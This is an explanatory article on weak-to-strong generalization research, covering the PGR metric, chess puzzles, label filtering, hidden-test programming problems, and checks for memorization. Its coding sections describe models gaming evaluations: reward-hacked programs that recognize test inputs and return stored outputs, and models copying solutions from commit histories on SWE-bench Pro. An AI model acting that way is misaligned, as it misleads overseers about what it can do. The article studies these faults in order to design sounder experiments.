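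PGR can fall even when larger students play no worse. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, its student 30%, and the ceiling model 45%. The PGR is 10/25, or 0.4. If a larger student also solves 30%, but its ceiling is 80%, the PGR drops to 10/60, or about 0.17. The larger student plays as well as the smaller one, but has much more ability that training on the weak labels didn't bring out. Burns and colleagues saw something like this with their smallest supervisors, where accuracy stayed roughly flat as student size increased. They also write that some of the curves may bend downwards, so the largest students may have got worse.

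In both chess and the language tasks, larger students agreed with their supervisors less often. On the language tasks, larger students were also more accurate, and their additional disagreements were mainly with the supervisor's mistakes. In chess, larger students trained by the smallest supervisors were only about as accurate as smaller ones, despite disagreeing with the labels more often.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

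Since small gaps worked much better than large ones, Burns and colleagues tried crossing a large gap in several steps, which they call bootstrapping. The smallest model labels puzzles to train a somewhat larger one, which then labels new puzzles for a still larger one, and so on up to the largest model. They used two intermediate models, so each chain had three rounds of training, each with its own 50,000 puzzles.

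An invented example shows why this can help. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and three successively larger student models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. Each student recovers half the gap between the solve rate of the model that labelled its data and its own ceiling.

| Student | Score of the model that labels its data | Student's ceiling | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First intermediate model | 20% | 40% | 30% |
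| Second intermediate model | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Largest model | 45% | 80% | 62.5% |

The PGR from the original supervisor to the largest model's ceiling is 42.5/60, or 0.71. The largest model would have scored 26% if it had trained directly on the original supervisor's labels and recovered a tenth of the gap.

In the chess experiment, bootstrapping raised the PGR, especially for the larger students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. On the language tasks, the improvement was small in preliminary tests, and on the chat preference data there was none. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the PGR on those tasks had not fallen as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so smaller steps could help less.

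In bootstrapping, each intermediate model can correct some of the labels it receives because its own pretraining gave it more chess ability than the model that produced them. To oversee AI by the same method, humans would need a series of AI systems, each only slightly more capable than the last and trustworthy enough to supervise the next.

### What the models knew before training

The pretraining data of the GPT-4 models included chess games, restricted to players with an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player. The largest students had therefore seen a great deal of skilled play in the same notation as the puzzles. This was a clear case of pretraining leakage, although the games didn't reliably show the best moves, since nobody had marked them and good players make mistakes.

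Burns and colleagues measured each model's zero-shot baseline, its score on the puzzles before any fine-tuning. This baseline improved with model size. Some students of very weak supervisors scored below their own baseline, which means that training on the weak labels made them worse at the puzzles.

PGR does not show whether training helped the student, because it measures improvement from the supervisor's score, not from the student's score before training. Suppose the supervisor solves 15% of the puzzles, the untrained student 35%, the student after training 30%, and the ceiling model 70%. The PGR is 15/55, or 0.27, which counts as weak-to-strong generalization by the usual definition, even though the student solved more puzzles before training.

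The zero-shot baseline doesn't perfectly measure what the student could already do. A pretrained model continues a game the way players in its data would, and in a puzzle position many of them would miss the best move. Training on weak labels may teach the student that the task is now to find the best move, but it may also teach the student to make the supervisor's mistakes. A student that ends up close to its baseline could have gained from learning the task and lost from learning the mistakes. This difficulty doesn't arise in experiments that have trained chess models only on weak players' games to test whether a model can surpass all the play it has seen.

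### Training on easy puzzles only

Human overseers would probably label easy problems well and hard ones badly. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy puzzles and then tested them on hard ones. This measured generalization from easy to hard puzzles without the effect of label errors.

Lichess puzzles are convenient for this because each has a difficulty rating. The site treats every attempt as a rated game between the player and the puzzle, so a puzzle that strong players fail gets a high rating. Burns and colleagues set six cutoffs for the easy puzzles, from 800 to 1300 in steps of 100, and trained a separate set of models at each. They used 50,000 puzzles to train each model, except at the lowest cutoff, where only 25,000 were available. They classed puzzles rated 2000 or above as hard.

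Training only on easy puzzles improved the models' scores on the full test set, even at the lowest difficulty cutoff. The improvement generally extended to harder puzzles than those they had trained on, often to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On the hard puzzles, the models scored about the same as before training, or slightly worse.

The higher average therefore came from easy and medium-difficulty puzzles. In weak-to-strong experiments, a student could likewise beat its supervisor on average without doing better on the puzzles that the supervisor finds hardest. An experimenter can check for this by reporting scores separately for each band of difficulty, which takes no extra work with Lichess puzzles because they already have difficulty ratings.

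Burns and colleagues point out that the ratings are an imperfect measure of how hard the puzzles are for models. The ratings reflect how hard people find the whole sequence, but the models had to give only the first move, and a puzzle with an obvious first move may become difficult later. Models may also find different puzzles hard than people do. Both problems would weaken the distinction between easy and hard puzzles, so the sharp difference in the results is more notable.

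### Filtering the supervisor's labels

If some of a weak supervisor's labels are much more reliable than others, the student might do better training on only those. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. In both chess and the language tasks, this helped when label accuracy was around 60%, but not once it reached 70% to 80%.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) judge reliability from the supervisor's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. Their chess experiment has five steps.

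1. Fine-tune a small model briefly on 10,000 puzzles with correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it solve a second set of puzzles with known answers. For each one, save the activations in its last layer at the end of its answer.
3. Train a small neural network to estimate from these activations whether the move is correct.
4. Let the supervisor label new puzzles, score each label with the network, and keep the 50,000 with the highest scores.
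5. Fine-tune the strong student on those.

The network is the trust function. It requires answers in step 3, but not for the new puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured how well networks trained on different amounts of data could distinguish correct moves from wrong ones. Accuracy here is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen correct move higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 50%.

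| Labelled puzzles used to train the network | Correct move ranked above wrong move |
|---|---|
| 100 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 89% |
| 50,000 | 96% |

The best network was therefore trained on as many correct answers as the ceiling model. Someone who had those 50,000 answers could train the student on them directly. The method makes more sense when correct answers are available for one set of problems and the student has to learn from another. Uzunoğlu and colleagues test this case with science questions and mathematics, but in chess both sets came from the same Lichess data. A network trained on chess and applied to general-knowledge questions reached only 56%, so the filter doesn't carry over to a very different task.

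The filter also discards most of the labels. In one chess test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues set the threshold so that fewer than 10% of the remaining labels would be wrong, and the filter kept 16.1% of the original labels. At that rate, 50,000 training puzzles require a pool of about 310,000. Lichess, which has millions of puzzles, or a generator can supply that many, but finding enough could be difficult where problems are scarce.

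The students came from two families of open models, OLMo2 and Qwen3, and the smallest model in each family was the supervisor. The OLMo supervisor solved 28.5% of the test puzzles and the Qwen supervisor 6.9%. The table gives model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Student | All labels, random sample | Most confident labels | Trust function | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1 | 34.7% | 37.1% | 37.4% | 37.7% |
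| OLMo2, 7 | 37.0% | 39.9% | 41.2% | 52.9% |
| OLMo2, 13 | 38.3% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 | 10.6% | 11.5% | 15.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 | 22.1% | 23.0% | 25.4% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 | 27.0% | 36.9% | 35.4% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 | 33.7% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3, 14 | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The trust function beat a random sample of labels for every student, and it beat selection by the supervisor's confidence for all but the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The term "near-lossless" in the paper's subtitle fits the results for the Qwen students but not for the larger OLMo ones. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo model fell 13 points short of the score it reached with correct answers. Its PGR was 0.50, compared with 0.38 for the random sample. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report 76.1% recovery for the same student because they measure from the untrained model's score instead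 of the supervisor's.

Part of the students' lead over their supervisors comes from additional training. The OLMo supervisor trained on 10,000 puzzles and the students on 50,000. A student the same size as the supervisor, trained on a random sample of the supervisor's labels, beat it by 6.2 points. The 13-billion-parameter student beat it by 9.8, so greater size accounts for only 3.6 points of that lead. Experimenters who want to isolate the effect of a stronger student should also train a student the same size as the supervisor.

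At four of the five Qwen sizes, students trained on filtered labels did better than students trained on correct answers. This is possible because the two groups trained on different puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the supervisor's moves on the filtered puzzles with the Lichess solutions, the largest Qwen student scored 43.6%, close to the 44.1% it reached with the supervisor's moves and well above the 39.9% from ordinary training on correct answers. The choice of puzzles therefore explains most of that student's advantage. The filter favours easier puzzles, but difficulty isn't the whole explanation, since a random sample of labels with the same mix of difficulty gave the largest student only 35.9%. At 8 billion parameters, filtered puzzles with the Lichess solutions gave 36.2%, slightly below ordinary training, so the choice of puzzles doesn't explain the result there. A fair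 ceiling would come from training on correct answers to the same puzzles the student trained on.

The experiment counted some of the supervisor's correct moves as errors. About 95% of the moves that the filter kept for the Qwen students matched the Lichess solution. Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked the rest with Stockfish and report that 66.1% led to a winning mate. Many of these were probably alternative checkmates of the kind that Lichess accepts, but the experiment required an exact match.

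### Why the untrained models scored 0.0%

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a chess score of 0.0% for every untrained model, and their recovery figures depend on it. The group explains that the models often failed to write a valid move, which is also why it had to fine-tune the supervisors first. The prompt listed the pieces and their squares, which is a much less common way to describe a position than the game notation that Burns and colleagues used. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a model couldn't play chess, because it might have recognized the right move in a more familiar format.

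The scores of students with less training support this. After training on correct answers to 5,000 puzzles, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 1.7% of the test puzzles. After 10,000 it solved 18.6%, and after 50,000 it solved 23.0%. The students trained in batches of 128 puzzles and saw each puzzle once, so the rise from 1.7% to 18.6% took about 39 more updates. Much of that gain probably came from learning to answer in the required form.

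An experimenter could check whether the untrained model lacks chess skill or is only unfamiliar with the answer format by putting a few solved puzzles in the prompt, or by having it choose from a list of legal moves. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of the students' chess skill came from the weak labels and how much they already had. The score of zero is also weak evidence that the model had not memorized the solutions, because a model trained on them in one format might not reproduce them in another. Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose chess for their detailed analysis to avoid concerns about contaminated data, but the Lichess puzzles and solutions are public.

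### Chains with a filter

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also applied bootstrapping to Qwen models, starting with the 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor and using each student to supervise the next. Without a filter, the chain raised the 14-billion-parameter student's score from 38.1% to 39.1%. With the trust function at every step, the score rose from 44.1% to 48.2%. Training the same student directly on filtered labels from the 8-billion-parameter model gave 46.1%, so the filtered chain did better than starting with a stronger supervisor.

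The filter therefore added much more than the chain did. It also needed more correct answers, because each new supervisor in the chain requires a new trust function, which takes that particular model's activations as input. The OpenAI chains used correct answers only to train the first supervisor.

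## Using programming problems with hidden tests

A programming problem gives a model a specification of what a program should do and asks it to write the program. The prompt may also include a few sample tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. To score the program, the experimenter runs it on hidden tests, which use other inputs that the model never sees. A program normally has to pass all of them to count as correct.

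Two correct programs may look nothing alike, so the experimenter can't grade the model's program by comparing it with a stored solution. The experimenter instead runs the program on hidden tests, but passing them doesn't prove that it works on all inputs. Like a chess engine's evaluation, the resulting ground truth is good evidence but not proof. A wrong program can pass the tests (a false pass), and a correct program can fail them (a false rejection).

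### Composing a fresh problem

An experimenter can generate programming problems from a small set of operations, say 20 simple things to do to a list of whole numbers.

1. Compose a reference program by drawing operations at random. Suppose the draw gives "keep only the positive numbers", "drop repeats" and "replace each number with the running total".
2. Derive the specification. Each operation has a fixed description, and the generator joins the descriptions in order. They have to be exact: "drop repeats" should state that the first occurrence stays.
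3. Generate inputs, such as the list 4, −2, 4, 1.
4. Run the reference program on them to compute the outputs. Here it keeps 4, 4, 1, reduces that to 4, 1, and returns 4, 5.
5. Put one or two of these tests in the prompt as samples and hide the rest.

Twenty operations in chains of six give 64 million programs, but many do the same thing. For example, reversing a list just before sorting it has no effect on the result. The experimenter can run all the programs on the same inputs and keep only one from each group whose outputs always match.

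If a specification lists the steps in order, the task is mostly to translate them into code. To make the problem harder, the experimenter can describe only the result or give only examples of inputs and outputs. However, several different programs may fit the examples, and the hidden tests will reject all but one kind. Researchers who test whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills also use new families of programming problems.

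### How many tests a wrong program can pass

If a wrong program fails on a share p of random inputs, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

| Share of inputs on which the program fails | Passes 10 tests | Passes 100 tests | Passes 500 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.25% | 98% | 78% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Ordinary mistakes can have failure rates as low as these. Suppose a model solves the problem above but takes the running totals before it drops repeats. For 4, −2, 4, 1, its program returns 4, 8, 9 instead of 4, 5. The mistake changes the output only when a positive number repeats. If each input is a list of five numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, about one list in 400 exposes the mistake, so the program has a 29% chance of passing 500 tests. If the numbers lie between −5 and 5, about a third of the lists expose it, and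 the chance of passing even ten tests is 2%.

The choice of inputs can matter more than their number, because some cases almost never come up at random. If a program fails only when its two input numbers are equal, and each is drawn at random from a million possible values, it fails one test in a million, so 500 random tests would almost certainly miss the error. The experimenter should add boundary cases, such as an empty list, a one-element list, a list of identical numbers and the largest permitted values. Adversarial inputs, designed around mistakes that a model is likely to make, are also useful.

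Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, showed how much difference better tests make. They used HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 Python problems with an average of 9.6 tests each. One problem is to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The numbers in the original tests happened to come out in order, so the program passed.

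To find such errors, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT read each reference solution and propose about 30 difficult inputs. A program then made many small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. For 83 of the problems, the group also wrote conditions for a valid input, so that programs wouldn't fail for mishandling invalid ones. The new version, HumanEval+, averages 764.1 tests per problem. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model that had scored below ChatGPT on the original tests, scored above it on the new ones, with 67.1%. An experimenter who relied on the original tests could have chosen the stronger of these two models as the weak supervisor.

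The group then looked for a small selection of tests that would work nearly as well. The table shows GPT-4's score under each selection, so a lower score means the tests caught more errors.

| How Liu and colleagues chose the tests | Average number of tests | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Run every branch of the reference program | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Catch small bugs planted in the reference program | 11.4 | 82.9% |
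| Catch wrong programs written by other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All three criteria | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% |

Wrong programs from other models were the best guide for choosing test inputs, presumably because models tend to make similar mistakes. An experimenter can collect such programs from models that take no part in the experiment and add inputs until every wrong program fails.

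The reference program may also be wrong. Liu and colleagues rewrote the HumanEval solutions, compared the two versions' outputs, and found defects in 18 of the originals (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs, and three were too slow. One was supposed to check whether a date was valid but rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. A generator that builds problems from 20 operations needs fewer checks, since a second programmer only has to rewrite those operations, but a bug in one operation affects every problem that uses it.

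### What false passes do to the PGR

False passes raise scores without necessarily changing the PGR. Suppose the supervisor really solves 20% of the problems, the student 40% and the ceiling model 60%, for a PGR of 0.5. If a tenth of each model's wrong programs pass the hidden tests, the measured scores are 28%, 46% and 64%, and the PGR is still 0.5.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) changes when some models' errors are harder to catch than others'. On HumanEval, about half of the GPT-4 programs that failed the full set of tests had passed the original ones, compared with about 5% for the much weaker CodeGen-2B. A strong model's wrong programs are often nearly right, so a small set of tests is more likely to miss their errors. In a weak-to-strong experiment, this would tend to raise the ceiling more than the supervisor's score, and the effect on the PGR would depend on how subtle the student's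 mistakes are.

### Tests that reject correct programs

False rejections are common in benchmarks made from real software projects. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. In each problem, the model has to change the code to resolve an issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers have already resolved. Some hidden tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others pass on the old code and check that the change hasn't broken anything else. Many of the tests were written to check the developers' particular fix, so other correct fixes may fail them.

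In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reported an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of implementation that a correct program didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a solution that used another name failed.
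- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

These percentages apply to problems that a strong model often failed, where false rejections are most likely. They come to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. This is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. Problems that models usually solve may instead have tests that are too easy to pass.

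Faulty tests of this kind also reward recall, because a model that has memorized the developers' fix can supply names that the tests require but that can't be inferred from the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that wasn't in the description, and the model's written reasoning mentioned when the developers might have added it.

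OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public set). Software engineers also reviewed the 286, five to a problem, and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. A separate audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable problems at 15–24%.

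OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it includes problems with false passes. The engineers chose inadequate test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review in 4.1%. Models can therefore still pass some "broken" problems. The best models reached 80.3%, so they must have passed at least 56 broken problems, even by the lower count of 200.

The benchmark also gave models access to solutions in their working environment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. An experimenter who generates problems should keep the reference program and the hidden tests on a different machine from the one that runs the model's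 code.

Generated problems avoid most of these faults because the specification comes from the same operations as the reference program. The remaining risk is an ambiguous description, such as one that doesn't specify which of two repeated numbers to keep. To find these cases, an experimenter can ask several strong models to solve each problem. If their programs all produce the same outputs but the reference program's outputs differ, the description or the reference program probably needs correcting.

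False rejections that affect all three models equally leave the PGR unchanged, though they narrow the gap and make the result noisier. But they don't always affect the models equally. A ceiling model that trains on reference programs can learn an unstated convention from them, such as keeping the first of two repeated numbers. A weak supervisor's programs may apply that convention inconsistently, so a student that trains on them may not learn it. The tests would then reject some of the student's reasonable programs, and the PGR would be too low.

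### Fitting the visible tests

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to program, rewarding each program that passes a set of tests. These tests count as visible because their results shape the model, whether or not they appear in the prompt. A wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so training makes both more likely.

Suppose that in 100 attempts at a problem, a model writes ten correct programs and five wrong ones that pass the tests. A third of the rewarded programs are wrong. If a harder problem yields only one correct program and five wrong ones that pass, five-sixths of the rewarded programs are wrong. Hard problems with few tests are therefore the most likely to teach the model bad habits. In the extreme case, the model writes a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored outputs instead of computing them.

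This can distort the PGR badly if the final score uses the same tests. In the invented example above, the student really solves 40% of the problems. If training has taught it to write programs that fit the tests, and half of its wrong programs pass, it scores 70%. The ceiling model, whose wrong programs pass only a tenth of the time, scores 64%, so the student appears to have recovered more than the whole gap. An experimenter with a reference program can avoid this by generating new inputs for the final test. If a model's pass rate is much higher on the training tests than on new tests for the same problems, that suggests it has fitted the training tests.

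Training on test results doesn't always do harm. *PreciseCoder* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only passing tests on a code-repair task. A 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 42.4% to 49.8% on LiveCodeBench, where models write programs from scratch, but fell from 85.9% to 64.6% on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what short programs do. A 9-billion-parameter model improved on both. The smaller model evidently lost some ability outside its training task, but the comparison doesn't establish that fitting the tests caused this.

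In a weak-to-strong experiment, rewards based on the reference program's outputs would give the student ground truth, as the factoring checker would. To keep the supervision weak, the supervisor has to write the programs that the student imitates, judge the student's programs, or work out the tests' expected outputs itself. In the last case, its mistakes produce tests that reject correct programs and may accept wrong ones.

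### Weak-to-strong results on code

There appear to be few published weak-to-strong results on code. Two experiments from 2026 have very different designs, and only one reports a PGR.

In the contest that Wen and colleagues ran between human researchers and AI agents, the coding task was to judge whether programs were correct. The problems came from TACO, a public collection of programming exercises, and various language models wrote the solutions. The supervisor and student trained on easy and medium problems, and the test included harder ones. Half of the solutions were correct at every level of difficulty, so a model couldn't score well by marking every solution to a hard problem wrong.

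The agents had developed their methods on chat preferences, and the team then applied two of them to code, adjusting only the settings. Anthropic reports that the better one reached a PGR of 0.47 on code, about double the best result from the methods that human researchers had tuned, and 0.94 on mathematics. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's judgements before training, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics.

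The coding task had a shortcut despite the balanced labels. The agents worked out how to group solutions by the model that wrote them, and some models' solutions were correct more often than others'. A student could learn the same pattern and score well without checking any code. Balancing correct and incorrect solutions within each model's output would remove this shortcut. The task's design also makes errors in the hidden tests more damaging. If the experimenter uses the tests to decide which solutions are correct, every false pass labels an incorrect solution as correct, and a student that spots the bug is marked wrong.

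Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, had the models write programs. The supervisor was Qwen3-8B-Base, which the group had already trained with test rewards, and the student was the larger Qwen3-14B-Base. The group tried several ways of training the student:

- Test rewards alone, with no supervisor.
- Matching the supervisor. The student writes a program, and at each step training moves its preferences for the next token towards the supervisor's.
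- Adding the supervisor-matching objective to the test rewards, with a weight that falls to zero during training.
- The group's own method, which compares the supervisor before and after its training with test rewards. The difference shows which tokens that training made more likely. The student still learns from test rewards, but the method strengthens the part of each update that lies along this difference, whether it points the same way or the opposite way.

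The scores are averages over four public sets of programming problems, one of them HumanEval+.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 38.15% |
| Student before training | 27.71% |
| Student, test rewards alone | 35.76% |
| Student, matching the supervisor | 38.46% |
| Student, test rewards and matching | 36.33% |
| Student, the group's method | 40.13% |

Only the student that matched the supervisor learned without test rewards of its own. It scored 0.3 points above the supervisor on average, ahead on two sets of problems and behind on two, so it showed almost no weak-to-strong generalization. The group's method did better, but its student learned from both the supervisor and ground truth.

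Park and colleagues do not report a PGR for these results, and the table has no usable ceiling. The student trained on test rewards alone scored below the supervisor, so using its score as the ceiling would make the gap negative. The trained students' scores are also averages over five points during training, so they partly measure how quickly each student learned. A proper ceiling would be the final score of a student trained on correct programs or test rewards until it stopped improving.

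## Checking that the model solves the problems and does not recall them

Fresh problems make recall unlikely, but that argument depends on counting the problems a generator can produce and guessing how many of them are in the pretraining data. An experimenter can also test the model directly. The table lists five checks, roughly from least to most demanding. An experimenter might withhold four things: the instance, its answer, the method of solution, and knowledge of the domain. The last column shows which of these each check covers; none covers knowledge of the domain.

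| Check | Result that suggests recall | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Search for duplicates | The problem is in the training data, or the model can complete it from its opening words | Instance and answer |
| Regenerate the problem with new names and numbers | The score drops | Instance and answer |
| Compare problems from before and after the training cutoff | The score is higher on the older ones | Instance and answer |
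| Test ranges and families kept out of training | The score drops outside the training range | Method, if the experimenter controls all the training data |
| Change a rule | The model gives the answer that was right under the old rule | Method |

Another test, training a copy of the student on false labels, shows whether the labels caused the improvement at all.

### Searching the data, then the model

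A few developers, including OLMo's, publish their pretraining data, so an experimenter can search it for the test problems, ignoring differences in names and wording where possible. Most developers keep their data private, so the experimenter can only examine the model itself for signs of recall.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without seeing the whole question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a May 2025 edition of another benchmark, LiveMathBench, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem.

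Larger models recalled more of the benchmark. Given the same 60% of each problem, the base models of the newer Qwen3 family completed 21.8% of MATH-500 problems at 4 billion parameters, 32.0% at 8 billion and 43.6% at 14 billion. In a weak-to-strong experiment on this benchmark, the larger student would therefore beat its smaller supervisor partly by recalling more of the test.

The prompt format matters too. When Wu and colleagues put the truncated questions into Qwen2.5-Math-7B's chat template (the markers that separate the turns of a conversation), the model's share of right answers fell from 53.6% to 20.2%. The chat version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model completed only 7.4% of the problems. An experimenter should therefore try several formats and include the base model.

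Some endings are easy to guess, so the probe needs a baseline. When shown 80% of the text, Llama3.1-8B completed three of the 30 questions from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition held after the model's training data ended. Problems made of random digits are much harder to complete by guessing. A model that sees all but the last eight digits of the product of two ten-digit primes has about one chance in 40 million of guessing them, so even one correct completion would be strong evidence of a leak.

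### New names and numbers

For the next check, the experimenter keeps the structure of a problem, draws new names and numbers, and compares scores on the two versions. The new numbers should come from the same range as the old ones, because harder arithmetic could also lower the score, and the drop could be mistaken for evidence of recall.

With a public generator, an experimenter can test the model on problems generated from a published seed and others from a private seed, using the same settings. Both sets come from the same distribution, so a difference in accuracy larger than expected by chance would suggest that the model had trained on the published set.

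A model can solve problems whose numbers have been changed and still depend on familiar wording. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) changed the numbers in common benchmark problems and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly. The model often writes Python code in its answers and predicts the output, because it can't run the code. When the researchers retold the same problems with a different story, the model stopped writing code. They conjecture that its pretraining data included many solutions with code like this.

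New numbers therefore rule out a memorized answer, but the model may still be using a memorized method that certain wording triggers. Testing for that requires changing the wording too. The results also show that a model can both recall problems and have the skill to solve them, since the same model could recite more than half of MATH-500 and still handle new numbers.

### Before and after the cutoff

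Comparing problems by date works well for problems that people write, such as competition questions, and for positions from games they play, such as chess. But difficulty can change from year to year. Wu and colleagues' AIME results show how an experimenter can avoid this problem by also shortening the questions. Their scores are averages over sixteen attempts.

| Share of the question shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 2025 | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, 2024 | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, 2025 |
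|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.3% | 6.9% | 5.4% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 14.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 40% | 14.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Both models did worse on the full 2025 questions, possibly because the 2025 competition was harder, but difficulty can't explain why Qwen scored 14.2% on the 2024 questions with more than half of the text missing. With only one attempt per question, scores on the full questions would not have suggested recall, because Qwen solved four of the 30 in 2024 and five in 2025.

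### Ranges and families kept out of training

An experimenter who trains a student on knights-and-knaves puzzles with three to five people can test it on puzzles with seven, or on a different family of logic problems. A sharp drop in accuracy suggests that the student learned something that works only in the training range. A good score is harder to interpret, because the student may have seen seven-person puzzles in pretraining even if they were kept out of fine-tuning.

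To be sure what a model was trained on, the experimenter has to train it from scratch. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, did this with a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The GPT-4 models were trained on chess games among much other text, but this one was trained only on chess positions, each paired with the move that Stockfish chose. From about 528 million positions, the researchers removed some 2.5 million that can arise only after a pawn has been promoted to another piece. These positions had either more pieces of some kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens, or two bishops belonging to one player on same-coloured squares.

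They then tested the model on positions of the kinds they had removed and on stranger ones.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the withheld piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
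| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Two kings, 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The rules of movement carried over almost completely to the withheld puzzles. Every illegal move there involved a pinned piece, one that can't move because it shields its king from attack. The model made this mistake in four of the 342 positions that had such a piece.

The quality of the model's moves carried over less consistently. Puzzles have one good move by design, so agreement with Stockfish is a fair measure, and the model's agreement fell by less than three points. A starting position has several good moves, so a player can choose well and still disagree with Stockfish. The model clearly failed on the boards crowded with knights, where its move was among Stockfish's ten best only 13.8% of the time.

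Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, which makes memorized openings useless. Mészáros and colleagues entered the model in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. But against people and programs on Lichess, its rating was about the same in both games, 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960.

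The researchers suggest that human players also lose their memorized openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for moves as before. If so, the Lichess ratings hide a real loss of strength, because the human opponents also got weaker. The rating of an earlier and much smaller transformer fell further. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that it had a Lichess rating of 2054 in standard blitz chess but 1539 in Chess960, where it played against other programs.

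### Changing a rule

The most demanding check changes a rule so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. In the puzzle about Ada, Ben and Cleo, Ada says that Ben is a knave, Ben says that Ada and Cleo are of the same kind, and Cleo says that Ben is a knight. Under the usual rule, Ada is a knight and the other two are knaves. If the experimenter announces that knights always lie and knaves always tell the truth, that answer fails, because Ada would be a knight telling the truth about Ben. The only correct answer is then that Ada and Ben are knights and Cleo is a knave.

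The experimenter should use only puzzles that have exactly one solution under the familiar rule and a different single solution under the new rule, and count how often the model gives the familiar rule's solution. With three people there are seven wrong answers, so a model that picks wrong answers at random would give that one about one time in seven. If it makes up a much larger share of the wrong answers, the model is applying the familiar rule out of habit or has missed the instruction. A few one-step questions about the new rule can help distinguish these two causes.

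Mészáros and colleagues tested their chess model on Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. Black can't give checkmate, so it has to capture every pawn to win. The model made legal moves 96.0% of the time, but it finished last in its tournament and played better than only 8.4% of players on Lichess. It won 76 of its 250 tournament games as Black and 31 of 250 as White.

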